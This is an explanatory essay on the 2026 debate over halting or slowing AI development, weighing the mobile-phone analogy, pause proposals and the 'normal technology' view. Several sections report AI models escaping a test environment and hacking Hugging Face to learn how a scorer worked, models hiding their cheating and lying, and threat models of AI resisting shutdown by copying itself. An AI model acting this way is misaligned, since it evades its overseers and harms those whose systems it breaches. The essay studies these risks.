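# Whether to halt AI development at a chosen point or let it proceed, and what early warnings about mobile phones show

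## The question and the argument from mobile phones

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise requires human thought, such as writing, programming and mathematics. Its most advanced systems are improving so quickly that researchers, campaigners and legislators now disagree about whether development should continue. Some want developers to stop at a chosen point because they fear that people will lose control of the systems. Others doubt these warnings, expect large benefits in medicine, science and economic growth, and want development to proceed. The heads of several leading AI companies want it to continue more slowly.

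People who doubt warnings about AI often appeal to history, and an everyday example is the mobile phone. They argue that if someone had warned against the first mobile phones, nobody could have said where to stop, and the warning would only have divided people into those who believed it and those who laughed at it. They think a call to halt AI would have the same result.

### Models, training and alignment

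The dispute concerns AI models, which are programs that acquire their abilities through training rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, computers perform an enormous number of calculations on data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Pretraining, the stage that gives a language model its basic abilities, is the most expensive and time-consuming, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Developers call the amount of calculation "compute" and measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication.

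A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a rule for "frontier models" applies to different systems each year, while a rule for models above a fixed amount of compute keeps the same threshold.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers shape behaviour indirectly, through training, and then have to test the system to find out how it behaves. In *Stop!*, a plea to the people building frontier AI, Ralston (2026) argues that nobody yet knows how to align models reliably, and therefore that nobody can be sure how a much more powerful model would act.

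Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026, defines it more broadly. The bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A model roughly as able as a competent professional could meet the first part of that definition, though few people would call it superintelligent. Two people who both want to stop short of superintelligence may therefore want to stop at quite different points.

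Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Accounts differ on whether it has begun. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it is starting to happen across the industry. The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* defines it as AI that designs its successors with little or no human help, and says that no such system exists. Both can be right, because the first account may include partial automation that the second excludes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes using AI as an aid in development, which developers already do, from full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. The full form is more alarming because each round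 could begin as soon as the previous one ended, with nobody checking the result in between.

### Halting, slowing down and regulating

A halt is a stop to the development of more capable AI systems, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Existing systems may stay in use, and Ralston, for one, wants society to spread the technology it already has. The stopping point is the date, amount of compute, level of ability or safety condition at which the halt would begin. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and reviews in place. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a British legislator, backs a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing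 so.

A slowdown, or pacing, deliberately reduces the speed at which AI systems become more capable, without stopping their development. In Amodei's September essay, training and technical progress continue under pacing, but companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also distinguishes pacing from stopping in writing reported by Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman*.

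Ordinary regulation sets conditions on how companies build, test and sell a product, such as a duty to assess a model's risks and report serious incidents. These rules can delay a product because tests take time, but the delay is a side effect. The United States already has a much weaker form of oversight. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

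The line between a halt and a slowdown is not always clear. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, which UA.News called a pause. It was closer to a slowdown, since one company delayed one stage of one model and continued smaller-scale research. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei also wants a law that would let regulators block the training or use of models above set levels of capability unless their safeguards had kept up. For a developer whose model was blocked, this would feel much like a halt.

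### Where matters stand in December 2026

Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world and so gave safety researchers little to study. ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) reports that by July 2026 two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, connected to the internet and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. That same month, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition stating that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to roughly that summer. Insiders have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful, so their forecasts deserve less weight than the break-in, which has already happened.

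The leading companies now say they favour slowing down, some campaigners and legislators want a halt, and no binding halt exists. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation to slow the field instead. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. About a week earlier Sanders had repeated his demand for a pause and a ban, and others had called for an immediate stop to the training of new frontier models, as Common Dreams reported. In September the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said his bill was unlikely to pass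 a Republican-controlled Congress and noted Trump's resistance to sweeping oversight. That assessment predates the November elections, after which Sanders addressed a "new Democratic majority".

### The argument, step by step

Some people in the current debate compare AI to mobile phones, usually in passing. In *Free AI* (Townhall, 2026), the columnist John Stossel begins by saying that cell phones made his life easier, then argues that the United States should not slow AI down. He leaves the reasoning between those two points mostly implicit. The strongest version of that reasoning is as follows.

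1. In the 1980s or 1990s, someone warns that mobile phones will do serious harm and calls for their development to stop.
2. Phones improve by small steps: a lighter handset, a better battery, text messages, a camera, a connection to the internet. No step differs enough from the one before it to stand out as the place to stop.
3. Nobody can settle at the time whether the warning is right, because the harms would take years of use to appear. People judge it by temperament and by whom they trust, and they split into believers and scoffers.
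4. Phones spread anyway, because customers want them and many firms in many countries compete to supply them.
5. Decades later most people are glad of their phones. A successful halt would have deprived them of something they value.
6. AI resembles the mobile phone in the respects that matter. It is useful, it improves by degrees, rivals compete to build it, and its gravest harms are still predictions.
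7. A call to halt AI will therefore probably prove mistaken, will have no defensible point at which to apply, and will divide people without changing what happens.

The argument depends mostly on step 6, but the phone story also has weaknesses. It includes a warning but no attempt to halt phones. Step 4 therefore shows that phones spread despite an objection, not that they would have spread even if governments had acted together to stop them. Step 5 judges the warning by an outcome nobody knew at the time, but a precaution can be sensible even if it turns out to be unnecessary, like fire insurance on a house that never burns.

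Fair Observer's timeline of scares about new media lists brain cancer as the early fear about cellphones and the loss of face-to-face contact as the later one. Both are harms to users and their habits. Most calls to halt AI are based on the fear that the product itself will act against people's wishes, which has no close parallel in phones.

### Three claims in one conclusion

Step 7 combines three claims: early warnings are unreliable, no stopping point can be justified, and intervention only divides people. Each could be true even if the others are false, so later sections test them separately.

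The claim that early warnings are unreliable has the most support from writers on technology. The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fears rise to a peak, fade as the public embraces the new tool, and are eventually ridiculed. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, recalls that newspapers in the 1940s called the first electronic computers a controlled monster and warned that the monster might soon be in control. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, treats history as a helpful and reassuring guide to AI. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* offers a possible explanation for such warnings: scary stories attract larger audiences than happy ones, so companies and commentators keep producing them. If that is right, the number of warnings is weak evidence of the size of the danger.

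How far does a record of false alarms (warnings of serious harm that later evidence did not bear out) count against a halt? Let *p* be the probability that the warning is right, *L* the loss if it is right and nobody acts, and *C* the cost of halting, including the benefits that people would miss. If a halt would reliably prevent the loss, it is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Past false alarms are a reason to lower *p*, but they do not reveal *L*. The two sides disagree most about *L*, since Ralston argues that people who lose control of AI may never recover it. As an illustration rather than an estimate, if the loss were a thousand times the cost of halting, a warning with a one-in-500 chance of being right would justify the halt. The formula is easy to abuse, because anyone who imagines a large enough loss can use it to forbid almost anything, so whoever uses it has to defend the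 numbers. The source of a warning also matters. A petition signed by the people who build a technology is not quite the same kind of evidence as a newspaper's alarm, although the CSIS point about attention applies to companies too.

The claim about stopping points draws on how technologies grow. *The Boring Truth About AI*, by Amar Bhidé in Project Syndicate, lists mobile telephony among technologies, from steam engines to vaccines, that developed gradually, through many participants, and defied control from the top. A modest version of the claim, that nobody can identify the one correct place to stop, is surely true of phones and probably of AI. The argument needs a stronger version, that no stopping point is enough better than the others to justify imposing it. Current proposals leave this open. Sanders and Casar name a level of ability, but "a broad range" of tasks is loose wording for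 a rule that carries a criminal penalty. Amodei would have a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, and Diario TI notes that his essay proposes no values for them.

The claim that intervention only divides people contains two predictions: that it will divide people, and that it will achieve nothing else. A warning might split the public and still lead to a rule that works, or it might split nobody and achieve nothing. Stossel's column is mainly about the second prediction. He doubts that international coordination to slow a technology has ever worked, and expects China to press on if American companies hold back. The phone story can't settle that, because nobody in it tries to coordinate. The division it describes is also hard to interpret, since people might have quarrelled over phones just as much if no one had called for a stop.

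## The case for halting AI development

People who want a halt disagree about how long it should last, but most make roughly the same argument. AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost everything. Such a system might pursue aims that nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Developers don't yet know how to prevent this and may not find out in time. Because the failure could be permanent, they conclude that development has to stop before such a system exists.

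Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* and attach a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

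These advocates of a halt are not hostile to technology in general. Scher and colleagues concede that a ban is not usually the best way to handle a dangerous technology, but argue that superintelligence is an exception. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares complain that American regulators hold back medicines, housing and nuclear power far too much. Someone could share their view of AI and still think it would have been silly to stop the mobile phone.

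### How people could lose control

Training rewards a model for completing tasks, and long tasks require it to plan and get around obstacles. If the model's aims differ from what people want, attempts to correct it or switch it off become obstacles too. A system far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking might overcome them, for example by copying itself to other computers or paying someone to help it. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could end in extinction. The system might kill people deliberately, perhaps to stop them building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

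Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic, focuses on AI's dependence on people. On the podcast Manifold, he described an AI that could build its own infrastructure and improve itself without human help. It would no longer need people and might find them too slow. He compared the result to what humans have done to other species. Today's models are a long way from this, since people still run the power stations, make the chips and repair the machines.

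Many researchers doubt that the danger is so great. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%, even assuming such AI would arrive. Scher and colleagues reply that even 10% is unacceptable, because governments require strict precautions in the nuclear industry against accidents hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In the previous section's inequality, *p* can be modest when *L* is the loss of everyone.

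That reply depends on a trustworthy value of *p*, but the available values are personal judgements. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, called 10% "a not unreasonable estimate", but that he was echoing one of Anthropic's staff, so the two figures are not really independent. Insiders have also misjudged the timing. The writer Cal Newport remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That mistake is a good reason to distrust short deadlines, though it doesn't refute the underlying worry.

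### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until this year, the argument about control relied mostly on theory and laboratory tests. Then OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also carried out hacks on their own, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026). Fortune (2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as a tangible example of AI doing what would be a crime if a human did it.

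The incidents support part of the case for a halt. The models went beyond their assigned tasks, the safeguards around them failed, and oversight was slow. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place on 11–13 July, but the company did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. This week-long delay shows that OpenAI did not have firm control of its agents.

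The incidents give much less support to the claim that AI will try to take power. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. Anthropic attributed its own cases to misconfigured tests, which engineers can fix. People also regained control. The models treated a security barrier as an obstacle to a task, somewhat as the theory predicts, so the incidents are a reason to raise *p*. How far to raise it depends on whether a much more capable system would behave the same way behind better barriers, which these cases can't show.

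Some informed people may have changed their minds about AI's risks. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, long expected that AI would advance fairly gradually and that developers would make it safe. Semafor reports that in September he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also announced then that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team.

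### Whether alignment will be ready in time

The second premise is that nobody can reliably align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers can sometimes find which of a model's internal numbers relate to a topic, but can't adjust them by hand to give the model a chosen goal. Researchers also can't be certain how the model would act in a situation unlike its training.

Scher and colleagues also argue that companies that can't control today's models are unlikely to be ready for a system that outthinks them. Users can still craft inputs that get round a model's restrictions. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks to earn a good score, and sometimes lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger likewise says that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for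 superintelligence". His colleague Samuel Marks adds that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, which is evidence against the view that the fear comes from ignorance of the technology.

None of this proves that alignment is impossible. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He has also complained that the weak models of 2023 taught safety researchers little, and a halt now could similarly leave researchers studying outdated systems. More capable models might also do some of the safety research.

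*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) is a response from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from aligning superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI, and thinks the work needs many years of slowdown. Waiting for better models to study is also risky, because developers would have to recognise the last safe model when they had it, and then stop. Tallinn told CogX, a technology festival, that part of the danger is that nobody knows exactly where the cliff edge is.

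Both sides accept that the problem is unsolved but disagree about how fast safety research can go and what it needs. A halt helps only if researchers use the time well. It is hard to predict how much they could learn from existing models, but those models have plenty of unsolved problems to work on.

### A failure that nobody could undo

If mobile phones had turned out to be seriously harmful, doctors would have seen cases build up, and manufacturers or governments could have changed the product. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive even unprecedented disasters from people misusing AI, including wars and biological attacks. They treat loss of control differently because people who had been permanently disempowered by an AI system could not correct it. They could no longer make the technology safe in the usual way, by using it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it.

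A history of false alarms could never include a warning of extinction that came true, because anyone who reads it belongs to a society that survived every technology in it. The absence of such cases is therefore less reassuring than it looks, though this doesn't make the present warning about AI any more likely to be right.

Small risks also add up. If each new generation of models carries a chance *q* of an irreversible failure, the chance of getting safely through *n* generations is

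(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each generation carries a 2% risk, the chance of getting through 20 generations without disaster is about 67%, which leaves roughly a one-in-three chance of disaster. These numbers are illustrative, and the risk per generation, *q*, need not stay constant. It could rise as models become more capable or fall as researchers learn from tests and near misses, but they can't reduce it by learning from the irreversible failure itself.

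Supporters of a halt also conclude that the two possible mistakes are unequal. If governments stop AI and later find that they were too cautious, they can allow it again, but if they let it continue and lose control, they can't go back. This is a strong argument, though it makes halting sound more reversible than it is. Ending the halt would not help patients who had died waiting for treatments that better AI would have found. A worldwide system for controlling computing could also outlive its purpose. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course creates more.

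Critics can also argue that loss of control would come gradually, with smaller failures first. The July incidents fit that picture well, since they were serious and public, and people survived them. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that there may be no "warning shots", or that people may not respond to them effectively. The first claim looks weaker after July, but the second is harder to judge. Anthropic's six-week postponement is a response, but a small one if the incidents were a preview of something much worse.

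### What would stay in use

Supporters of a halt argue that the public would lose less than people expect. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ChatGPT would not have to go away and "wouldn't change quite so often". Businesses could spend years working out how to use the models they already have. Yudkowsky and Soares would also allow exceptions for medical AI if it had adequate oversight and did not become dangerously general.

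In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) similarly argues that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI systems inside a "Gate", his limit on general-purpose AI significantly more capable than the leading systems of early 2024. He adds that many of the benefits promised beyond the Gate come with large risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the existing tools people could keep using would depend on what inspectors could verify. If inspectors could not distinguish everyday use of a model from secret development, governments might have to restrict both. Existing tools would also become outdated. Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training above a compute limit that some existing models already exceed, so companies could keep running those models but not train replacements on the same scale.

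The medical exception works if specialised systems can make most of the discoveries. But if medical progress comes instead from AI that is good at research in general, the useful ability is much the same as the dangerous one, and no exception can separate them. Yudkowsky and Soares say the public is mostly not clamouring for the developments it would miss. That may be true of a slightly better chatbot, but current demand is a poor guide to the value of treatments nobody has heard of yet. Scher and colleagues are more open about the drawbacks of a halt, listing lost capabilities, costs to industry and financial markets, and the surrender of the American lead.

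### How long a halt would last

The best-known call for a halt was also one of the mildest. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The leading laboratories carried on, and a CogX interviewer speaking to Tallinn a year later took it for granted that development had accelerated. Musk built frontier models at his company xAI and, according to Scher and colleagues, explained that the race would happen even without him.

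This letter is AI's closest equivalent to the early phone warning. Developers went on to build models more powerful than GPT-4, the limit the signatories had proposed. People found the newer models useful, and nothing irreversible has happened so far. This weakens the case for stopping at GPT-4 more than it weakens the signatories' general concern, because they wanted time to prepare and had not predicted a catastrophe within six months. Most later proposals rely on governments because the voluntary appeal failed.

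The Statement on Superintelligence, which followed in October 2025, set conditions instead of a fixed period. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others asked for a prohibition that would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly backed them. Lord Hunt's moratorium would end on much the same terms. The wording doesn't specify who decides whether a consensus exists, and a few determined sceptics or optimists could dispute the matter for years. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can build them safely and under democratic control.

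Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. Scher and colleagues turn that idea into a treaty, which they expect to last for decades if necessary. They would halt development before AI could automate AI research, because they fear such AI could produce superintelligence within months or a few years. Aguirre goes furthest, calling for an indefinite limit on the computing used to train and run models. He says of crossing it, "Not now, perhaps not ever." Models have improved so much since he wrote in February 2024 that developers have probably already passed the point where he wanted them to stop.

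Tallinn made his most recent appeal in December 2026, on the BBC programme *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg*. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic investor warns AI could cause human extinction within years* (2026), he asked governments to temporarily halt the training of new models. Existing ones could stay in use while governments and researchers developed stronger safeguards and studied the risks. He warned of extinction within a few years unless governments act, though Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* quotes him in a form that reads like a flat prediction. ERR's *Jaan Tallinn* reports that he saw some progress in the Trump administration's decision to block the release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

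ERR also mentions critics who see such appeals from the industry as an attempt by large developers to protect their position. Tallinn's proposal is open to this suspicion because he has invested in Anthropic, and a halt that left existing models on sale would shelter the company from newer competitors. His motives don't affect whether the premises are true, but they are a reason to check the premises rather than accept them on his authority.

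The AI Futures Project also wants to halt AI research and development now. Lifland recommends that the United States do so as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks the measures companies have taken so far achieve little. Using a model, his group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he believes the estimate is slightly too low.

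A pause by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In June, Anthropic said that a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing" but warned against one company stopping alone, according to The Journal's *Anthropic calls for global 'pause' of AI development*. If negotiations collapsed and China seemed determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

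## The case for letting AI development proceed

People who oppose a halt disagree about AI. Some expect people to keep control of it, as they have with electricity and cars, and so see no reason to halt. Others accept that AI might kill everyone but think a halt would make matters worse. The first group mostly expects AI to change the world slowly, while many in the second expect fast change, so their arguments sometimes conflict.

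### AI as a normal technology

Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest statement of the first view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that people can and should stay in control of it, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor scientific breakthroughs. They don't consider AI trivial, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

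"AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages in a technology's path from the laboratory to wide use. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage is the slowest. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric generators. The large gains came only after they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

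Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conclude that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it. They think this would remain true even if AI began to improve itself, because a model can't remove limits in the outside world by improving its own design. If they are right, a government could leave the laboratories alone and regulate the hospitals, banks and carmakers that use their models.

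Amar Bhidé made a similar case a year earlier, in the Project Syndicate essay that lists mobile telephony among AI's predecessors. He thinks people who see an existential risk in AI are confusing a mania with useful progress. Speaking in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes dividing AI into its parts and applying rules that legislators already understand. He recalls that American states and Congress regulated railroads' prices when railroads controlled 90% of coal transport.

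Some senior Chinese figures also expect AI to stay controllable, according to the Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, calls AI an engineering system that humans built, and points to aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with steady innovation. Gao Wen, who directs a laboratory in Shenzhen, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is a significant exception because it covers the systems that supporters of a halt worry about.

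### What AI has delivered so far

The evidence that society adopts AI slowly is fairly good, although some of it is old. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so rarely that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The resulting gain in labour productivity was less than one percentage point. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures describe only the start of adoption.

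More recent measurements point to one reason for the delay. Narayanan (2026) reported in a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that AI agents had become much more accurate over about two years, while their reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent that scores 70% always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a company can safely give it those tasks. If it instead fails unpredictably at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything it does.

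He also estimates that coding and debugging made up only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is finding out what customers need, testing the result and taking responsibility for it. Even if AI did the coding and debugging instantly, an engineer would finish only about one and a half times as much work as before.

Jobs have also held up better than some experts predicted. Narayanan recalls that about a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton expected radiologists to be practically extinct within five years. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that their employment and wages are still rising. The evidence on translators is less clear. The 2025 essay lists them among the few occupations with substantial job losses, but in a lecture a year later Narayanan called their employment more or less stable.

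The benefits of AI so far are uneven. Narayanan and Kapoor describe professionals' gains from AI as typically modest, but the claims in mathematics are far more striking. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* reports that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming to settle 377 open questions. The columnist adds that his bank still can't build a chatbot that reliably sorts out a funds transfer.

All this suggests that ordinary businesses will adopt AI slowly. It is much weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model of their own as soon as it works. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, takes METR's November report on the automation of research at Anthropic as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. That forecast extrapolates a long way from one company, but banks' slow adoption of chatbots does not rebut it.

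Narayanan accepts that his framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, but he doubts that recursive self-improvement will break it soon. He says companies might use the phrase for little more than an automated search through small design changes, and that AI remains much better at tasks with checkable answers than at creative ones. Even a brilliant model could not skip the 10 to 15 years that clinical trials often take.

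A harmful system wouldn't have to wait for clinical trials, though. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to slowly adopt the technology. They are writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of an AI system acting on its own.

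### Correcting harms in use

Societies have made many technologies safer by using them, noticing what goes wrong and changing the product or the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the health software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but once hospitals were using it, it was found to miss two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was no help in finding undiagnosed patients.

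This method works only when harms appear early, stay small and can be undone. A harm that shows up late may have reached millions of people by the time anyone acts. A very large or permanent failure, the kind that supporters of a halt fear, may leave nobody able to learn from it. The harm from a bad sepsis tool meets all three conditions, since hospitals can stop using it. Social media is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that researchers still dispute the damage it does and that regulators have been slow to act. They also show that correction can take a very long time even when the harm is obvious, noting that in the early decades of the car, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

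They answer the fear of a sudden catastrophe by arguing that organisations give a system power gradually. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A deceptive model might behave well until it had power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI to catch it lying. Restricted permissions and human approval limit what the model can do if developers miss something. In their guide they say that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

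The attack on Hugging Face counts against that confidence, because the harm came during development, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about least. The barriers that failed belonged to one of the richest AI companies in the world. But correcting a technology while it is in use is supposed to begin with early, limited failures like this one.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large, but nobody has shown that they will hold for more capable agents.

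A related argument is that developers learn to make AI safe by building it. Self-driving cars improved over two decades as companies tested them in increasingly realistic conditions, and a halt would interrupt that learning. A halt would also deprive defenders of better tools. Google, for example, has added language models to the software it uses to search open-source programs for security flaws.

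This argument assumes that lessons from today's models will carry over to much stronger ones. Christiano gives a reason to doubt this. When developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, so they see less cheating and may think they have fixed the problem. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an interview in which Christiano says that current governance methods are probably too immature to notice when things start to go wrong. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) expects those answers to arrive too late and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

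Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk could be zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements resolved the question. They don't think a state should restrict people's freedom based on a guess that reasonable people can reject.

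This is a serious objection to the inequality *p* × *L* > *C*. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, and letting development proceed makes sense only if the risk is low enough. The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because watching an asteroid doesn't bring it any closer, whereas the most direct way to find out whether a superintelligence is dangerous is to build one. Scott Alexander, replying in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, objects to calling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority.

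### What a halt would cost

If better AI would cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay means more deaths and lower incomes. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it would be hubris or insanity to think the technology carries no risk, but he also calls building it one of the best ways for humanity to advance.

Narayanan doubts the argument from delay's assumption that a lack of better models is holding back AI's benefits. He thinks the economic potential is already there, and that realising it depends on reliability, regulation and the reorganisation of work. If he is right, a halt that left existing models in use would sacrifice fairly few benefits for some years. So the best-known argument for staying calm about AI also weakens the argument that delay would do great harm.

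A halt could delay new treatments, because researchers who discover a drug a year late will probably finish its trials a year late too. The loss is smaller if hospitals already have more promising drugs than they can test, since an extra discovery would have to wait anyway. The case against a halt is stronger if new models would soon lead to many cures, but those models would have to be far more powerful than today's. Anyone who thinks a halt would be both very harmful and unnecessary has to believe that AI will soon be extremely capable and also easy to control.

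Some opponents of a halt compare it to pausing electricity in 1880. They argue that people who favour technology in general but make an exception for AI would be giving up more and more over time. Simple economic models suggest that AI able to replace human labour could raise growth rates tenfold or more. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, while one growing at 20% doubles in about four. If most new inventions came from AI, stopping AI would stop most technical progress, just as a world without electricity would have missed most of the inventions of the twentieth century.

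The comparison holds only if AI replaces human labour very broadly, which it hasn't done. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay cites Thompson's observation that American economic growth has so far been average. A halt today would therefore give up a possible boom, and scientists and engineers would keep working with the tools they have.

A halt would also be more like freezing the design of generators and motors than banning electricity. A freeze in 1880 would have been a disaster, because Edison didn't open his first central power station until 1882. A freeze in 1910 would probably have done much less harm, because factories had hardly begun to take advantage of the motors they could already buy. AI in 2026 may be closer to electricity in 1910, since businesses use so little of what it can already do, but nobody can be sure what the next models would make possible.

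Jones (2024), in *The AI panic looks a lot like early criticism of electricity*, finds reassurance in the same history. However, the early critics of electricity and phones weren't warning about machines with their own aims.

### The powers a halt would need

A government that wanted to stop AI development would have to find out who was developing it. Kapoor and Narayanan think this would require powers that are dangerous in themselves. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, yet preventing their spread has still taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The techniques behind AI, by contrast, are well known, and rivals can match the leading models within months. As training became cheaper, officials would have to watch more and more computers, and might end up deciding what research people could publish.

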